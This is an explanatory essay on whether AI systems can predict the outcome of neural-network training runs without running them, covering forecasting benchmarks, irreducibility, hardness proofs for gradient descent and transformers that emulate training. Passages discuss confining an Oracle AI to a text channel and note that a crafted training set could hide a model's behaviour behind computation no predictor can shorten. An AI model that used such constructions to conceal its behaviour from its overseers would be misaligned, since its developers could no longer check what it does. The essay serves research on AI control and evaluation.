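# Whether an AI could replace training runs by simulating them internally

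## What it would mean to predict a training run without running it

Predicting a training run means stating what it would produce without executing it. Developers build modern AI systems by running a program that repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until the network does well on a large collection of examples. Training a large model can occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks, and researchers mostly learn what a change to the training process would do by training again and measuring the result. An AI that could predict the result would save much of that time and money. It would also matter to AI safety, where some proposals rely on a system that can reason about experiments but cannot perform them.

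### What happens in a training run

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model, the kind of network that continues a piece of text, has billions of them. Before training, the weights are random, and so is the output.

The loss measures how badly the network does on its examples. For a language model it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the word that actually came next. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, and a probability of 0.25 costs 1.39. Gradient descent lowers the loss in many small steps. At each step the program computes the gradient, a list with one slope per weight, where each slope measures how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. It then moves every weight a short way against its slope:

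θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ; Bₜ)

Here θₜ is the full set of weights after t steps, and Bₜ is the batch, the small sample of the data that the step uses. L is the average loss on that batch, and ∇L is its gradient. The learning rate η scales the step. Practical training programs add refinements, such as a running average of past gradients, but they repeat a similar update, often hundreds of thousands of times.

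A toy case with a single weight w shows what a shortcut would look like. Let the loss be (w − 3)², with w starting at 0 and the learning rate η set to 0.1. The slope at the start is −6, so the first step takes w to 0.6, the second takes it to 1.08, and later steps approach 3. After t steps the weight is exactly 3 − 3 × 0.8ᵗ, so we can calculate the weight after step 1,000 without taking the 999 steps before it. A real network has no formula this simple, because each gradient depends in a complicated way on all the current weights. Whether some other shortcut exists depends on whether training is computationally irreducible, meaning that no method can find its result substantially faster than running it.

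Chance enters a training run mainly through the random starting weights and the shuffling of the data, which decides what goes into each batch. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş et al., 2025) describes training as inherently sensitive to both. A seed, the number from which the computer generates its random choices, fixes both the starting weights and the data order. A training run is one complete execution of a training procedure, with fixed code, data, settings and seed, and it ends in a trained model. Researchers then freeze the weights and evaluate the model on examples it did not see in training.

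### Four things to ask of a predictor

Suppose a company plans to train a small language model to answer customers' questions. It could ask four different questions of a predictor, which here means any system that gives the result of a training run without doing the run.

| What the company wants to know | A question of that kind |
|---|---|
| Exact outcome | With seed 7, what value will the 5,000th weight have, and what will the model reply, word for word, to this complaint? |
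| Aggregate outcome | What share of 1,000 unseen questions will the model answer correctly? |
| Ranking of two options | Will it answer more of them with the present learning rate or with double that rate? |
| Behavioural outcome | When it does not know the refund policy, will the model admit that or invent one? |

Anyone who has the exact final weights can evaluate them to get the model's score. Knowing the score isn't enough to recover the weights, because many different sets of weights have the same score. Predicting which of two options will score higher requires less accuracy than predicting both scores, since a predictor that overrates both by ten points still ranks them correctly.

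Published tests ask for different kinds of prediction. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) asks which of two research ideas did better on a set of benchmarks. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) calls the same task "comparative empirical forecasting". *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in experimental research, asks for the score itself. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) also ask for the score in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, arguing that a choice between two ideas shows which one a model prefers but not by how much. One of their cases starts from a simple text classifier with a loss of 0.432. A language model proposed adding a second classifier and averaging the two sets of predictions. The predictor sees the task, the code, the old score and the proposed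 change, and has to predict the new loss, which was 0.361.

"The score" can mean the score of one particular run or the average over many runs with different seeds. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), the predictor must estimate the score of the single run with the randomness it was given, and the instructions explicitly rule out an average across seeds. Repeated runs vary, so a forecast that is right about the average can still be wrong about a particular run.

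Even running the experiment may not settle a behavioural question. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that nobody can directly measure whether a sufficiently advanced AI is aligned, meaning that it really pursues what its developers intend. Researchers measure stand-ins, such as tests of honesty, and then judge how much those reveal. Even a perfect prediction of the honesty test results would therefore leave open whether the model is honest, as would completing the run and testing the model.

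### How to score the predictions

Two measures of accuracy recur in this literature. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the order of the predictions matches the order of the outcomes, ignoring their size. It is 1 when the orders are the same, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. R², or explained variance, ranges from 0 to 1 and is the share of the variation in one set of numbers explained by a straight line fitted to the other set.

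Take three changes that improve a score by 1, 2 and 9 points, and a predictor that said 1, 2 and 3. The order is perfect, so Spearman's correlation is 1. R² is about 0.84, because the predictor missed how far the third change stood above the others. Had it said 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, R² would be 1 even though every figure is a tenth of the truth, since a fitted line absorbs an error of scale. For this reason Bansal and colleagues report the slope of the line separately. (Some researchers compute R² directly from the errors, with no fitted line. That version does punish errors of scale, and it can fall below zero.)

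Bansal and colleagues prefer R² to a rank measure because it indicates how much a predictor would help in choosing among many ideas. They note that, under a simple Gaussian model, the idea a predictor ranks highest gives on average √R² of the best idea's gain, with both gains measured from the average idea. A predictor with an R² of 0.25 would then yield, on average, half the best available gain.

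### Three ways to arrive at an answer

An emulating predictor carries out the training run's computation internally, step by step. A person who worked through the update formula on paper would also be emulating the run. Emulation requires the code, the data and the seed. If done without error, it gives the exact outcome, from which any other prediction about the run can be derived.

Extrapolation extends a pattern from training that has already been done, either smaller runs or the early part of the run being predicted. A researcher might train four small models, fit a curve to their losses and use it to estimate the loss of a model a hundred times larger. The result is normally an aggregate outcome, because a curve fitted to losses doesn't contain information about individual weights.

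A surrogate model is fitted to the results of past runs and maps a run's description to its result, using less compute than the run itself. It needs an experimental record, a store of past experiments with their measured results, and it does not carry out any of the training computation. Language models that forecast experiments are closest to this kind of predictor. Their record is partly the research literature they were trained on and partly whatever past results the prompt contains. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) describes LLAMBO, a method that puts earlier results into the prompt as examples and uses the language model as the surrogate. The boundaries between kinds of prediction are not sharp, though. The instructions in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* tell the predictor to distinguish direct analogy with past experiments from extrapolation based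 on a mechanism, which suggests that a single forecast can mix the two.

Many current AI systems can also write and run code. If such a system answers a question about a training run by launching the run and reporting the score, its answer will be right, but it has not predicted anything. The chips still did the full computation over several weeks and produced a trained model. The same instructions therefore forbid tools and web search.

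Emulation is harder to distinguish from actually running the training, because it also performs every step. The difference is that the steps happen within the predictor's own computation, so a system with no access to outside machines could in principle do it. Whether emulation would use fewer resources than the actual run is a separate question. Using a tool call to train a smaller model counts as extrapolation, because the run being predicted is never executed, but the smaller run still requires compute.

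### Where the question comes from

Predicting training runs is of interest partly because AI agents can now propose experiments far faster than anyone can train the resulting models. *TasteVal* points out that a researcher who can accurately predict an experiment's outcome does not need to run it, and can save the computing budget for experiments whose outcomes are uncertain.

The older source is a proposal in AI safety. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) describes an Oracle as a powerful AI that its builders isolate from the world except for a single output channel, which it uses to answer questions. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) suggests that an Oracle might help researchers with the technical and conceptual problems of designing autonomous AI agents. People could then get help with alignment from a very capable system before they had to trust any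 such system to act on its own.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, is most optimistic about automating alignment research that people can check by formal methods or empirical feedback, and considers conceptual work harder to automate. An Oracle can provide a proof through a text channel, but empirical feedback comes from running things. Bowkis and colleagues describe empirical alignment work as writing code, running experiments, designing evaluations, and red teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find its faults. An Oracle can write the code and design the evaluation as text, but it cannot run the experiment.

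People could carry out the training run for the Oracle and type the results back in. This may well be sensible, but each run would still use as many resources as before, and the Oracle would gain influence over the world with every experiment people carried out on its instructions. To do empirical research while fully confined, the Oracle would have to supply the experimental results itself.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn et al., 2023) comes close to proposing this. It considers an advanced language model as a pure predictor of what one would observe in the world, and one task it suggests is to "predict the results of humans doing AI safety research". A user might give the model the observation that a researcher has started a project and ask for an observation from one year later. The model would have to infer what happened in between. If the project was empirical, that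 would include training runs, and the prediction could be no better than the model's guess at their results.

### Two opening positions

In *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave the best-known reason to think that a text predictor might get good at predicting training runs. He was answering the claim that a system trained on human writing cannot become more capable than the people who wrote it. Language models are trained to assign high probability to whatever text comes next, and some of that text is the results sections of scientific papers. The scientists ran the experiment and wrote down what happened, but a model has to predict the numbers from the methods section, which is harder. Perfect prediction of text would therefore include predicting experimental results, including those of training runs.

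The argument establishes what training rewards, but several replies to the post question how much of that a model attains. One commenter saw no reason to think that networks of realistic size, trained on realistic amounts of data, could ever predict that well. Another compared the problem to a game of rock, paper, scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the cipher, yet a trained player would win a third of the time, so we could not infer that player's skill from the difficulty of perfect play. Yudkowsky restated the narrower point in a reply, that imitating human text does not limit a model to human ability. That seems right, but it does not show that a model could forecast a training run. Results sections also report mostly scores and comparisons, not the value of every weight, so even the reward Yudkowsky describes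 favours predicting aggregate outcomes and rankings over exact ones.

The opposing position is that even a superhuman intelligence needs trial and error. *Contra EY* (Nikita Sokolsky, 2022) argues this against an earlier essay by Yudkowsky. Most of the post concerns physical invention. The Wright brothers took four years to build a working aeroplane, and a superhuman inventor would still depend on factories and human hands. Little of that applies to machine learning, where the experiment happens on a computer. Sokolsky's reply to the idea that an AI could skip the trials by simulating them does apply. Following a forum comment by a user named anonymousaisafety, he points out that this idea assumes that a computation can reproduce the process perfectly and that it can do so efficiently.

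A training run is already a computation, so it meets the requirement of perfect reproduction, and the dispute is only about efficiency. The commenter supports the argument with problems whose exact solution takes exponentially longer as they grow. A training run looks like a milder case. Its number of steps is known in advance, so emulating it takes the same computation as the run plus some overhead. The open question is how much less computation an adequate answer could take. The commenter readily accepts that approximate answers can be useful. Electrical engineers use fast, rough simulations while they design a circuit, and the commenter mentions an Nvidia system that cut one three-hour calculation to three seconds at 94 per cent accuracy, but says an engineer would still want the slow, accurate simulation before manufacture.

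A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggests a way to reconcile the two positions. The commenter agrees that one can predict something without simulating it, but says that the more a prediction reveals about its subject, the more closely the predictor's workings must correspond to a simulation. If so, predicting which of two learning rates is better might take little computation, while predicting the exact final weights would take nearly as much as the training run itself. The commenter doesn't prove that this holds for training.

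A reader of Sokolsky's post raised a different objection, that an AI able to predict only some proteins would avoid the others in its designs. An AI doing machine-learning research could likewise favour training recipes whose results it can predict. That would help a developer who needs some recipe that works, but it would be less useful to a safety researcher who has to find out whether a particular model, trained in a particular way, will deceive its users.

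## What proofs say about shortcuts through gradient descent

Some training procedures are simple enough that a formula gives their result directly. For others, mathematicians have strong reasons to think no general shortcut exists. Ordinary neural network training does not clearly belong to either group, so conclusions about it depend largely on how far each set of proofs applies.

### Computational irreducibility

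Cellular automata are the standard examples of processes without shortcuts. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each holding a value such as 0 or 1. At every step, a rule sets each cell's new value based on its current value and its neighbours'. Some rules produce repeating patterns, so a formula can give the state after any number of steps. Other rules produce patterns so irregular that nobody has found a quicker way to learn the state after a million steps than to compute all million. The physicist Stephen Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science*, calls such a process computationally irreducible, meaning that predicting it takes "almost as many steps of computation as the evolution of the system itself".

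A chaotic system is hard to predict because we never know its starting state precisely enough, whereas an irreducible system takes just as much work to predict even when we know its rule and starting state perfectly. Someone with the code, data and seed of a training run would mainly face irreducibility.

*Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (Wolfram, 1985) argues that some physical systems are irreducible, meaning that no computer can predict them much faster than they run. Some physical systems can act as universal computers, which can run any program given the right starting state. A predictor is also a computer, so if it could always finish before the system it predicts, it could predict its own output before producing it, which is impossible. For a repetitive automaton, finding a cell's value after a million steps takes little more work than reading the seven digits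 of "1,000,000", while for an irreducible one it takes about a million steps. Wolfram suspects that irreducibility is common in nature, but he has a proof for only a few systems.

He also allows that simpler computations may still answer some questions about an irreducible system. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for such questions in the 256 automata where each cell is 0 or 1 and its next value depends only on itself and its two immediate neighbours. They used a method physicists call coarse-graining. For each automaton, they grouped the cells into blocks and gave every block a single value, which discards some detail. They then searched for a rule that updates the block values using only those values, so that one can run the coarse version without the fine one.

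One of Israeli and Goldenfeld's successes was with rule 146, an automaton whose patterns look random. Under this rule, a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours are 111, 100 or 001, and otherwise becomes 0. They grouped the cells into blocks of three and gave a block the value 1 only if all three cells were 1. The blocks follow a much simpler rule, in which a block stays 1 only if it and both neighbouring blocks are 1. This works because three adjacent 1s can arise only from five adjacent 1s, so a solid stretch of 1s loses one cell at each end at every step. We therefore know that a stretch of 3,000 will be gone after 1,500 steps, whatever the cells around it do, even if we can't predict the small-scale pattern.

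Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse description for 240 of the 256 automata, but some of these descriptions are of little use. Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 they knew to be provably irreducible, and the only easily predictable description they found for it amounts to the fact that the sequence 01010 never appears after the starting state. They found no coarse description for the remaining 16 automata and did not know whether more computing power would have helped. Their work shows that an irreducible system can have predictable large-scale features, but it doesn't guarantee that a given system has any worth predicting.

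In a neural network, the individual weights correspond to the cells, and the loss is one possible coarse description. Wolfram argues in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* that training works by finding irreducible computations that happen to do the task. His evidence is mostly pictures of very small models whose inner workings look complicated, which is not a proof. He grants that in large systems, aggregate quantities such as the loss during training follow smooth curves. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's loss to its size and data, are regularities of the same kind. Wolfram leaves open whether such regularities reveal anything about how the model processes information.

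### Logic gates made of training examples

Chatziafratis, Roughgarden and Wang (2019), in *On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent*, proved that gradient descent can carry out arbitrary computations even on a very simple model. The model is a support vector machine, a classifier that multiplies each input feature by its own weight and adds up the products. It predicts class +1 if the total is positive and class −1 if it is negative. Training uses one example at a time, in a fixed order.

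For an example with features x and label y, the loss is max(0, 1 − y(w·x)), where w·x is the total just described. If y(w·x) is above 1, the model has classified the example correctly by a large enough margin that the loss is zero, and the weights don't change. If y(w·x) is below 1, a step with learning rate 1 changes the weights from w to w + yx. Whether an example changes the weights therefore depends on their current values, which makes it possible to build logic gates.

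In the construction, a weight of +1 stands for true, −1 for false, and 0 for a value the circuit has not yet computed. Two examples are enough to reset a weight to 0 without knowing whether it holds +1 or −1. Both have label +1 and zeros for all other features. In the first, this weight's feature is −2. If the weight is −1, the product is 2 and nothing changes. If the weight is +1, the product is −2, so the step adds −2 and the weight becomes −1. It is now −1 in either case. In the second example, the feature is 1, so the product is −1 and the step adds 1, which leaves the weight at 0.

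The most important gate is NAND, which outputs false only when both inputs are true. NAND gates alone can form any logic circuit. Here the gate uses seven training examples, all labeled +1, which act on two input weights and one output weight.

| Two inputs and output | After example (0, 0, −1) | After example (−2, −2, −2) | After clearing both inputs | After example (0, 0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
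| (−1, −1, 0) | (−1, −1, −1) | (−1, −1, −1) | (0, 0, −1) | (0, 0, +1) |
| (−1, +1, 0) | (−1, +1, −1) | (−1, +1, −1) | (0, 0, −1) | (0, 0, +1) |
| (+1, −1, 0) | (+1, −1, −1) | (+1, −1, −1) | (0, 0, −1) | (0, 0, +1) |
| (+1, +1, 0) | (+1, +1, −1) | (−1, −1, −3) | (0, 0, −3) | (0, 0, −1) |

The example (−2, −2, −2) separates the last row from the other three. In the first three rows the products add up to 6, 2 and 2, all above 1, so the weights don't change. In the last row they add up to −2, so the step subtracts 2 from each weight. The remaining examples adjust the weights so that the output weight ends at −1 only when both inputs were true. Because the gate erases its inputs, the construction first copies them to spare weights, using another short series of examples.

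### What repeated passes can compute

The training set runs a whole circuit by listing the examples for every gate in order. Further examples compare the circuit's output with a chosen target, copy the output back to the inputs and clear the gates. The next pass through the same training set applies the circuit to its own previous output. A circuit with 100 output bits has about 10³⁰ possible outputs, so it might take an enormous number of passes to reach the target, if it ever does. The first weight stays at 0 until the circuit reaches the target and then becomes positive.

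The theorem is that deciding whether this weight ever becomes positive is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, meaning an amount that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long the computation takes. One example is deciding which player can force a win in a version of chess played on boards of any size. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in that class. Nobody has proved that such problems need more than polynomial time, but most computer scientists believe they do. If so, no general method can skip ahead through the passes and answer in polynomial time.

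The question has a yes-or-no answer, which suggests that a prediction can take a lot of compute even if it reveals little. Questions about aggregate quantities aren't necessarily easy to answer either. Chatziafratis and colleagues note that, with a small change to the construction, they can ask instead whether the overall size of the weights ever exceeds a threshold.

Developers usually make far fewer passes than this theorem requires. If they plan only a few, they can answer the question in reasonable time by running those passes. We can still infer a weaker conclusion about a single pass from the construction, though the theorem itself doesn't state it. Once the first pass has gone through the gates, training has evaluated the entire circuit, and if we leave out the clean-up, the final weights contain the circuit's output. Anyone who could state the exact weights after one pass, for every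 possible training set, could therefore evaluate every possible circuit.

This doesn't require much total work, since each example involves at most three weights and processing the examples takes about as long as reading them, but the work is hard to do in parallel. Chatziafratis and colleagues give a closely related result for a learning rate that shrinks during training. Finding the exact result of one pass is then P-complete, which means a computer can do it in polynomial time but probably can't speed it up much by spreading the work over many processors.

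### Other ways to program gradient descent

In the construction above, the training data contain the program. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, instead put the program in the network's design and starting weights. They prove that if some algorithm can learn a task in polynomial time from a polynomial number of examples, one can build a network of polynomial size that learns the task to nearly the same accuracy when stochastic gradient descent trains it on one example per step. The starting weights encode the learning algorithm, which the training steps then emulate, but they do not depend on the particular function being learned. The result holds with a moderate amount of noise in the gradients. A general theory of what stochastic gradient descent will produce would therefore have to cover every efficient learning algorithm.

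Abbe and Sandon also prove that the result fails for noisy gradient descent on very large batches. Their main example is parity. Someone secretly chooses a subset of the inputs, each of which is +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of the chosen inputs. Two different parities are completely uncorrelated, so an average over many examples gives almost no hint about which subset is the right one. The proof gives a lower bound on the share of wrong answers after training:

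error ≥ ½ − (J/σ)(1/m + C)^¼

Here m is the batch size, σ is the amount of noise, and C is the average squared correlation between two functions from the class. J is the sum of the sizes of the gradient steps that the same network would take on random labels. For parities over 40 inputs, C is 2⁻⁴⁰. With the full gradient, the term 1/m disappears and the last factor is 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001. If J/σ is 50, the trained network will be wrong at least 45 per cent of the time, on average over the possible subsets. The proof therefore lets us predict an average result without a training run, but only because the network learns almost nothing.

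*Universality of Gradient Descent Neural Network Training* (Welper, 2020) comes closest to showing irreducibility in Wolfram's sense. Welper adds layers to a network so that training it with a variant of gradient descent reproduces the steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each training step corresponds to one step of the machine, with a single step left over. The time hierarchy theorem implies that no method can predict the output of every program much sooner than the program finishes. It seems to follow that any shortcut for gradient descent must fail on some network, even when the predictor has a complete description of that network. Welper intends the network as a theoretical construction, not for practical use.

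### Finding good weights is a different problem

A better-known hardness result does not settle the matter, although it may seem to. Abbe and Sandon recall that finding the weights that best fit the training data is NP-hard. It is therefore at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and nobody knows a fast method for all of those. A version of the problem, deciding whether any weights fit the data to within a given error, is complete for a class called ∃R. Problems in ∃R reduce to asking whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in the real numbers.

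These results are about finding good weights, but a training run does not have to find the best ones. It follows its update rule for a set number of steps and ends wherever that leads. Similarly, no matter how hard it is to find the lowest point in a mountain range, we can find out where a walker who always takes the steepest way down will be after 500 steps by following the walker.

Optimisation can be hard where prediction by emulation is straightforward, but it can also be easy when no shortcut along the path exists. For example, the support vector machine's loss is convex, so it has no separate valleys in which training could get stuck, and standard methods find its minimum efficiently. Yet the path that gradient descent takes can encode a PSPACE-hard problem.

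### Where training has a formula

Least squares, of which the toy loss (w − 3)² is an example, is the main case in which we can skip steps. The model multiplies an input x by a weight w, and the loss is half the squared error, averaged over the examples. With one weight, this loss is a parabola. If w* is its lowest point and h its curvature, the slope at w is h(w − w*), and a gradient step gives

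wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηh(wₜ − w*)

Subtracting w* from both sides shows that each step multiplies the distance from w* by the same factor:

wₜ₊₁ − w* = (1 − ηh)(wₜ − w*)

After t steps we have multiplied the original distance by that factor t times, so

wₜ = w* + (1 − ηh)ᵗ(w₀ − w*)

Suppose the data consist of two points, an input of 1 with the answer 3 and an input of 3 with the answer 5. The curvature h is the average squared input, (1 + 9)/2 = 5, and the best weight is (1×3 + 3×5)/(1 + 9) = 1.8. Gradient descent starts at w₀ = 5 with a learning rate of 0.01. Each step multiplies the distance to the best weight by 0.95, so the first step takes the weight from 5 to 4.84. After 50 steps, the distance has been multiplied by 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.077. It has shrunk from 3.2 to about 0.246, which puts the weight at about 2.046. We can jump straight to this result by computing 0.95⁵⁰ with repeated squaring,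 which takes seven multiplications and doesn't use the data.

With many weights, h becomes a matrix and the formula has the same form. Chatziafratis and colleagues extend the shortcut to training on one example at a time. Each example corresponds to a matrix that transforms the weights. Multiplying these matrices gives one matrix for a whole pass, and repeated squaring gives the effect of many passes. For 1,000 examples and a million steps, this takes about 1,000 matrix multiplications. But multiplying two large matrices takes far more computation than a gradient step, so the method saves work only when the number of passes is very large compared with the number of weights.

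The circuit construction also does not work for least squares. Each example always applies the same linear transformation to the weights, with no threshold beyond which it stops having an effect. A series of linear transformations is still linear, so it cannot compute NAND, which is nonlinear.

Neural networks approach least squares in one special limit. As the layers become extremely wide, with suitable scaling, each weight needs to move only a tiny distance for the output to change as much as training requires. Over so short a distance the output is almost a linear function of the weights. The squared loss is then quadratic, and a formula similar to the one above applies. It uses the neural tangent kernel,

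K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

where ∇f(x) lists how the output for x would change with each weight at the start of training. The kernel measures how strongly a training step on x′ moves the output for x. Let fₜ be the list of outputs on the training examples after t steps, y the list of correct answers, and K the matrix of kernel values for all pairs of training examples. If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, then

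fₜ = y + (I − ηK)ᵗ(f₀ − y)

where I is the identity matrix. Take one training example with the correct answer 1, an initial output of 0, K = 2 and a learning rate of 0.1. After 20 steps the output is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 0.988. If an unseen input also starts at 0 and has a kernel value of 1 with the training example, its output moves half as far, to about 0.494. In the limit the kernel is the same for every random start, so the seed matters only through the initial outputs. The calculation can still be expensive, because a million training examples give a kernel matrix with a trillion entries.

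In a practical network, the weights move far enough to change the gradients, so the kernel changes during training. Finding out how it has changed generally requires following the training. This change also allows the network to develop new internal features, while in the kernel limit it can only recombine those it had at the start. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) notes that kernel models, unlike neural networks, also cannot represent functions that are quick to evaluate but very slow to learn, such as parity. This is because a kernel model's output is a weighted sum of comparisons with training examples, so evaluating it takes about as much work as training it. The formula therefore applies to simplified training that lacks some of the behaviour that might make real runs hard to predict.

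Furman and colleagues also discuss deep linear networks, which have several layers but compute only linear functions. Their training has exact solutions too, even though the loss is not quadratic in the weights. The network learns the components of its task separately, from the largest to the smallest. In networks that compute nonlinear functions, what one layer learns can depend on what another has learned, and no comparable general solution exists.

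### From the worst case to ordinary training

The training sets behind the PSPACE-hardness result are highly artificial. The examples encode the instructions of a computer program, so shuffling them would break it. Chatziafratis and colleagues also build their gates in a small two-layer neural network, where a single NOT gate takes 14 training examples and drives two of the weights up to 227,320 before returning them to ordinary values. Photographs and web pages are unlikely to contain anything similar by accident.

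Even in these artificial cases some things are easy to predict. For the support vector machine, Chatziafratis and colleagues point out that standard guarantees imply that online gradient descent, the one-example-at-a-time version they study, keeps the weights close to the single point that minimises the regularised loss, which is the loss plus a penalty on large weights. Someone could therefore estimate where the weights will end up, or how low the loss will get, by computing that point with another method. The PSPACE-hard computation takes place in the small movements that remain. This closely resembles rule 146, which is predictable over large stretches although its fine pattern looks random.

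Chatziafratis and colleagues relate their work to similar results about the simplex method, a standard procedure for finding the best solution to a problem with linear constraints, such as the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional requirements. The path the method takes can also reveal the answer to a very hard problem. People still use the method every day, and someone who only wants the cost of the cheapest diet can find it with a different algorithm. Hardness results about a path often do not extend to the quantity the user wants.

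The guarantee of convergence depends on a convex loss, and the loss of a typical neural network is not convex. Different runs can end at different weights, so there is no single known set of final weights to compute in advance. Any evidence that a network's loss or score is predictable has to come mainly from experiments.

No proof shows that ordinary data are free of the worst-case difficulty either. Furman and colleagues discuss the same gap for learning. Networks cannot efficiently learn parity by gradient descent, yet they learn many practical tasks well, so practical tasks must have some helpful property that parity lacks. For a simplified class of models, they prove that under certain conditions the loss has no bad valleys where training could get stuck, even for parity. Training can instead slow down near saddle points, where the loss is almost flat although lower values lie nearby.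 For parity, the area around a half-learned solution becomes flatter as the number of inputs grows. This helps explain why some tasks are slow to learn, but it does not identify the helpful property of practical tasks. Even a task that is easy to learn could produce exact weights that are hard to predict, which is plausible because real training runs are so sensitive to small changes.

Safety researchers cannot dismiss artificial training data altogether, because a training set may come from someone who wants to hide its effect. The constructions suggest that such a person could, in principle, make the trained model's behaviour depend on a computation that no predictor can shorten. The proofs do not show whether anyone could do this in a realistic network, with shuffled data and without the manipulation being obvious.

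## What it costs to emulate training inside another network

The constructions above show that gradient descent can carry out other computations, and the reverse is also possible. Researchers have written down weights that let a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, train a smaller model while it processes its input. The transformer's own weights stay fixed. A predictor could therefore emulate a training run in principle, but emulating a realistic run would take more computation than the run itself.

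### One gradient step in one layer

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which in a language model are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Each layer updates these lists, partly through attention, which passes information between tokens. Attention computes a query for the token it is updating, and a key and a value for each token it can draw on. It multiplies the query by each key, and the product determines how much of the corresponding value it adds. Standard attention first uses softmax to turn the products into positive shares that add up to 1, while linear attention uses the raw products.

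One layer of linear attention is enough for one step of gradient descent on least squares, as von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. In their construction, each token holds one training example, an input x and its answer y. A further token holds the new input, with a zero where the answer should go. If the emulated model starts with its weights at zero, its prediction for the new input after one step is

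ŷ = (η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_new)

where N is the number of examples and the sum runs over all of them. Linear attention can compute this directly, with the new input as the query, the training inputs as keys and their answers as values.

The least-squares example above has two data points, an input of 1 with the answer 3 and an input of 3 with the answer 5. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the new input is 2. Starting from a weight of 0, gradient descent finds that the slope of the loss is −(1×3 + 3×5)/2 = −9, moves the weight to 0.9 and predicts 1.8. Attention gets the same prediction without computing the weight. It multiplies the new input by each training input, which gives 2 and 6, then uses these to weight the answers, which gives 3×2 + 5×6 = 36, and multiplies the total by 0.1/2 to get 1.8.

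The same layer also subtracts the updated model's prediction from each training answer, leaving 2.1 and 2.3. A second layer repeats the calculation on these remainders and adds 0.9, bringing the prediction to 2.7. Two steps of gradient descent bring the weight to 1.35 and give the same prediction. Each further step takes one more layer.

Least squares can be solved directly with a formula, so nobody needs to emulate its training, but the method also extends to models without such a formula. In *Transformers as Statisticians*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) built transformers that approximate gradient descent on many other losses. If the loss is convex, L steps take L + 1 layers, and the total error grows only in proportion to the number of steps. For a two-layer neural network, L steps take 2L layers, and the guarantee is much weaker because the loss is not convex and a small error in an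 early step can lead to different weights later. These constructions also replace the softmax in attention with a simpler function that sets negative query-key products to zero.

Bai and colleagues built another transformer that handles a small version of the ranking question by emulating training under each setting and comparing the results. It fits the same regression to part of the examples with several strengths of the penalty on large weights, then checks each fit on the rest. It makes its prediction with a fit that did nearly as well as the best.

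### A transformer that trains a transformer

In *Trainable Transformer in Transformer*, Panigrahi, Malladi and colleagues (2023) went from such small models to an actual language model. Their construction, TinT, has just under 2 billion parameters, or weights, and emulates the fine-tuning of a model with 125 million. Fine-tuning is further training of a model after a long initial training run.

In a single pass over a text, TinT runs the smaller model on the first part, computes the loss and an approximate gradient, and updates the smaller model's weights. In the same pass, it then runs the updated model on the rest of the text and outputs that model's predictions.

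A network cannot change its own weights while it processes an input. TinT therefore stores the weights of the smaller model it trains among its own activations, the temporary numbers a network computes as it runs. Panigrahi and colleagues put these weights in extra tokens at the start of the input, where attention can read them. An older design, which moves numbers around like a Turing machine, needs at least 6.4 million parameters to multiply 768 weights by 768 activations and add up the products. With the extra tokens, the same operation takes 1.7 million. A language model performs this operation so many times that the older design would have needed trillions of parameters. TinT is still about 16 times as large as the model it trains.

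It also simplifies the gradient in three ways:

- It updates only the matrices that produce attention's values and leaves the query and key matrices as they were.
- It ignores how a change in the activations would alter which tokens attend to which.
- For layer normalisation, an operation that gives activations a standard mean and spread, it estimates the derivative by nudging the input slightly and measuring the change in the output.

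Panigrahi and colleagues note that an exact version is possible but would be orders of magnitude larger.

They tested the construction with two small language models, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Meta's OPT-125M, and compared it with real fine-tuning. One measure was perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss, so lower is better. With 30 per cent of each Wikipedia article used for training, GPT-2's perplexity was 25.6 without any update, 24.9 after real fine-tuning and 25.1 under emulation. Across the four splits, emulation achieved roughly two-thirds of the gain from real fine-tuning for GPT-2, and between half and all of it for OPT-125M.

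They also used seven text classification tasks. In the version below, OPT-125M trains briefly on the text of each question before answering it. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | No update | Real fine-tuning | TinT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subj (subjective or objective sentences) | 64.0 | 71.0 | 67.5 |
| AGNews (news topics) | 66.0 | 67.0 | 66.0 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 70.5 | 79.5 | 76.5 |
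| CR (customer reviews) | 64.5 | 71.5 | 69.0 |
| MR (film reviews) | 71.0 | 70.0 | 76.0 |
| MPQA (opinion phrases) | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.5 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 76.5 | 85.5 | 78.5 |
| Average | 68.6 | 73.2 | 72.0 |

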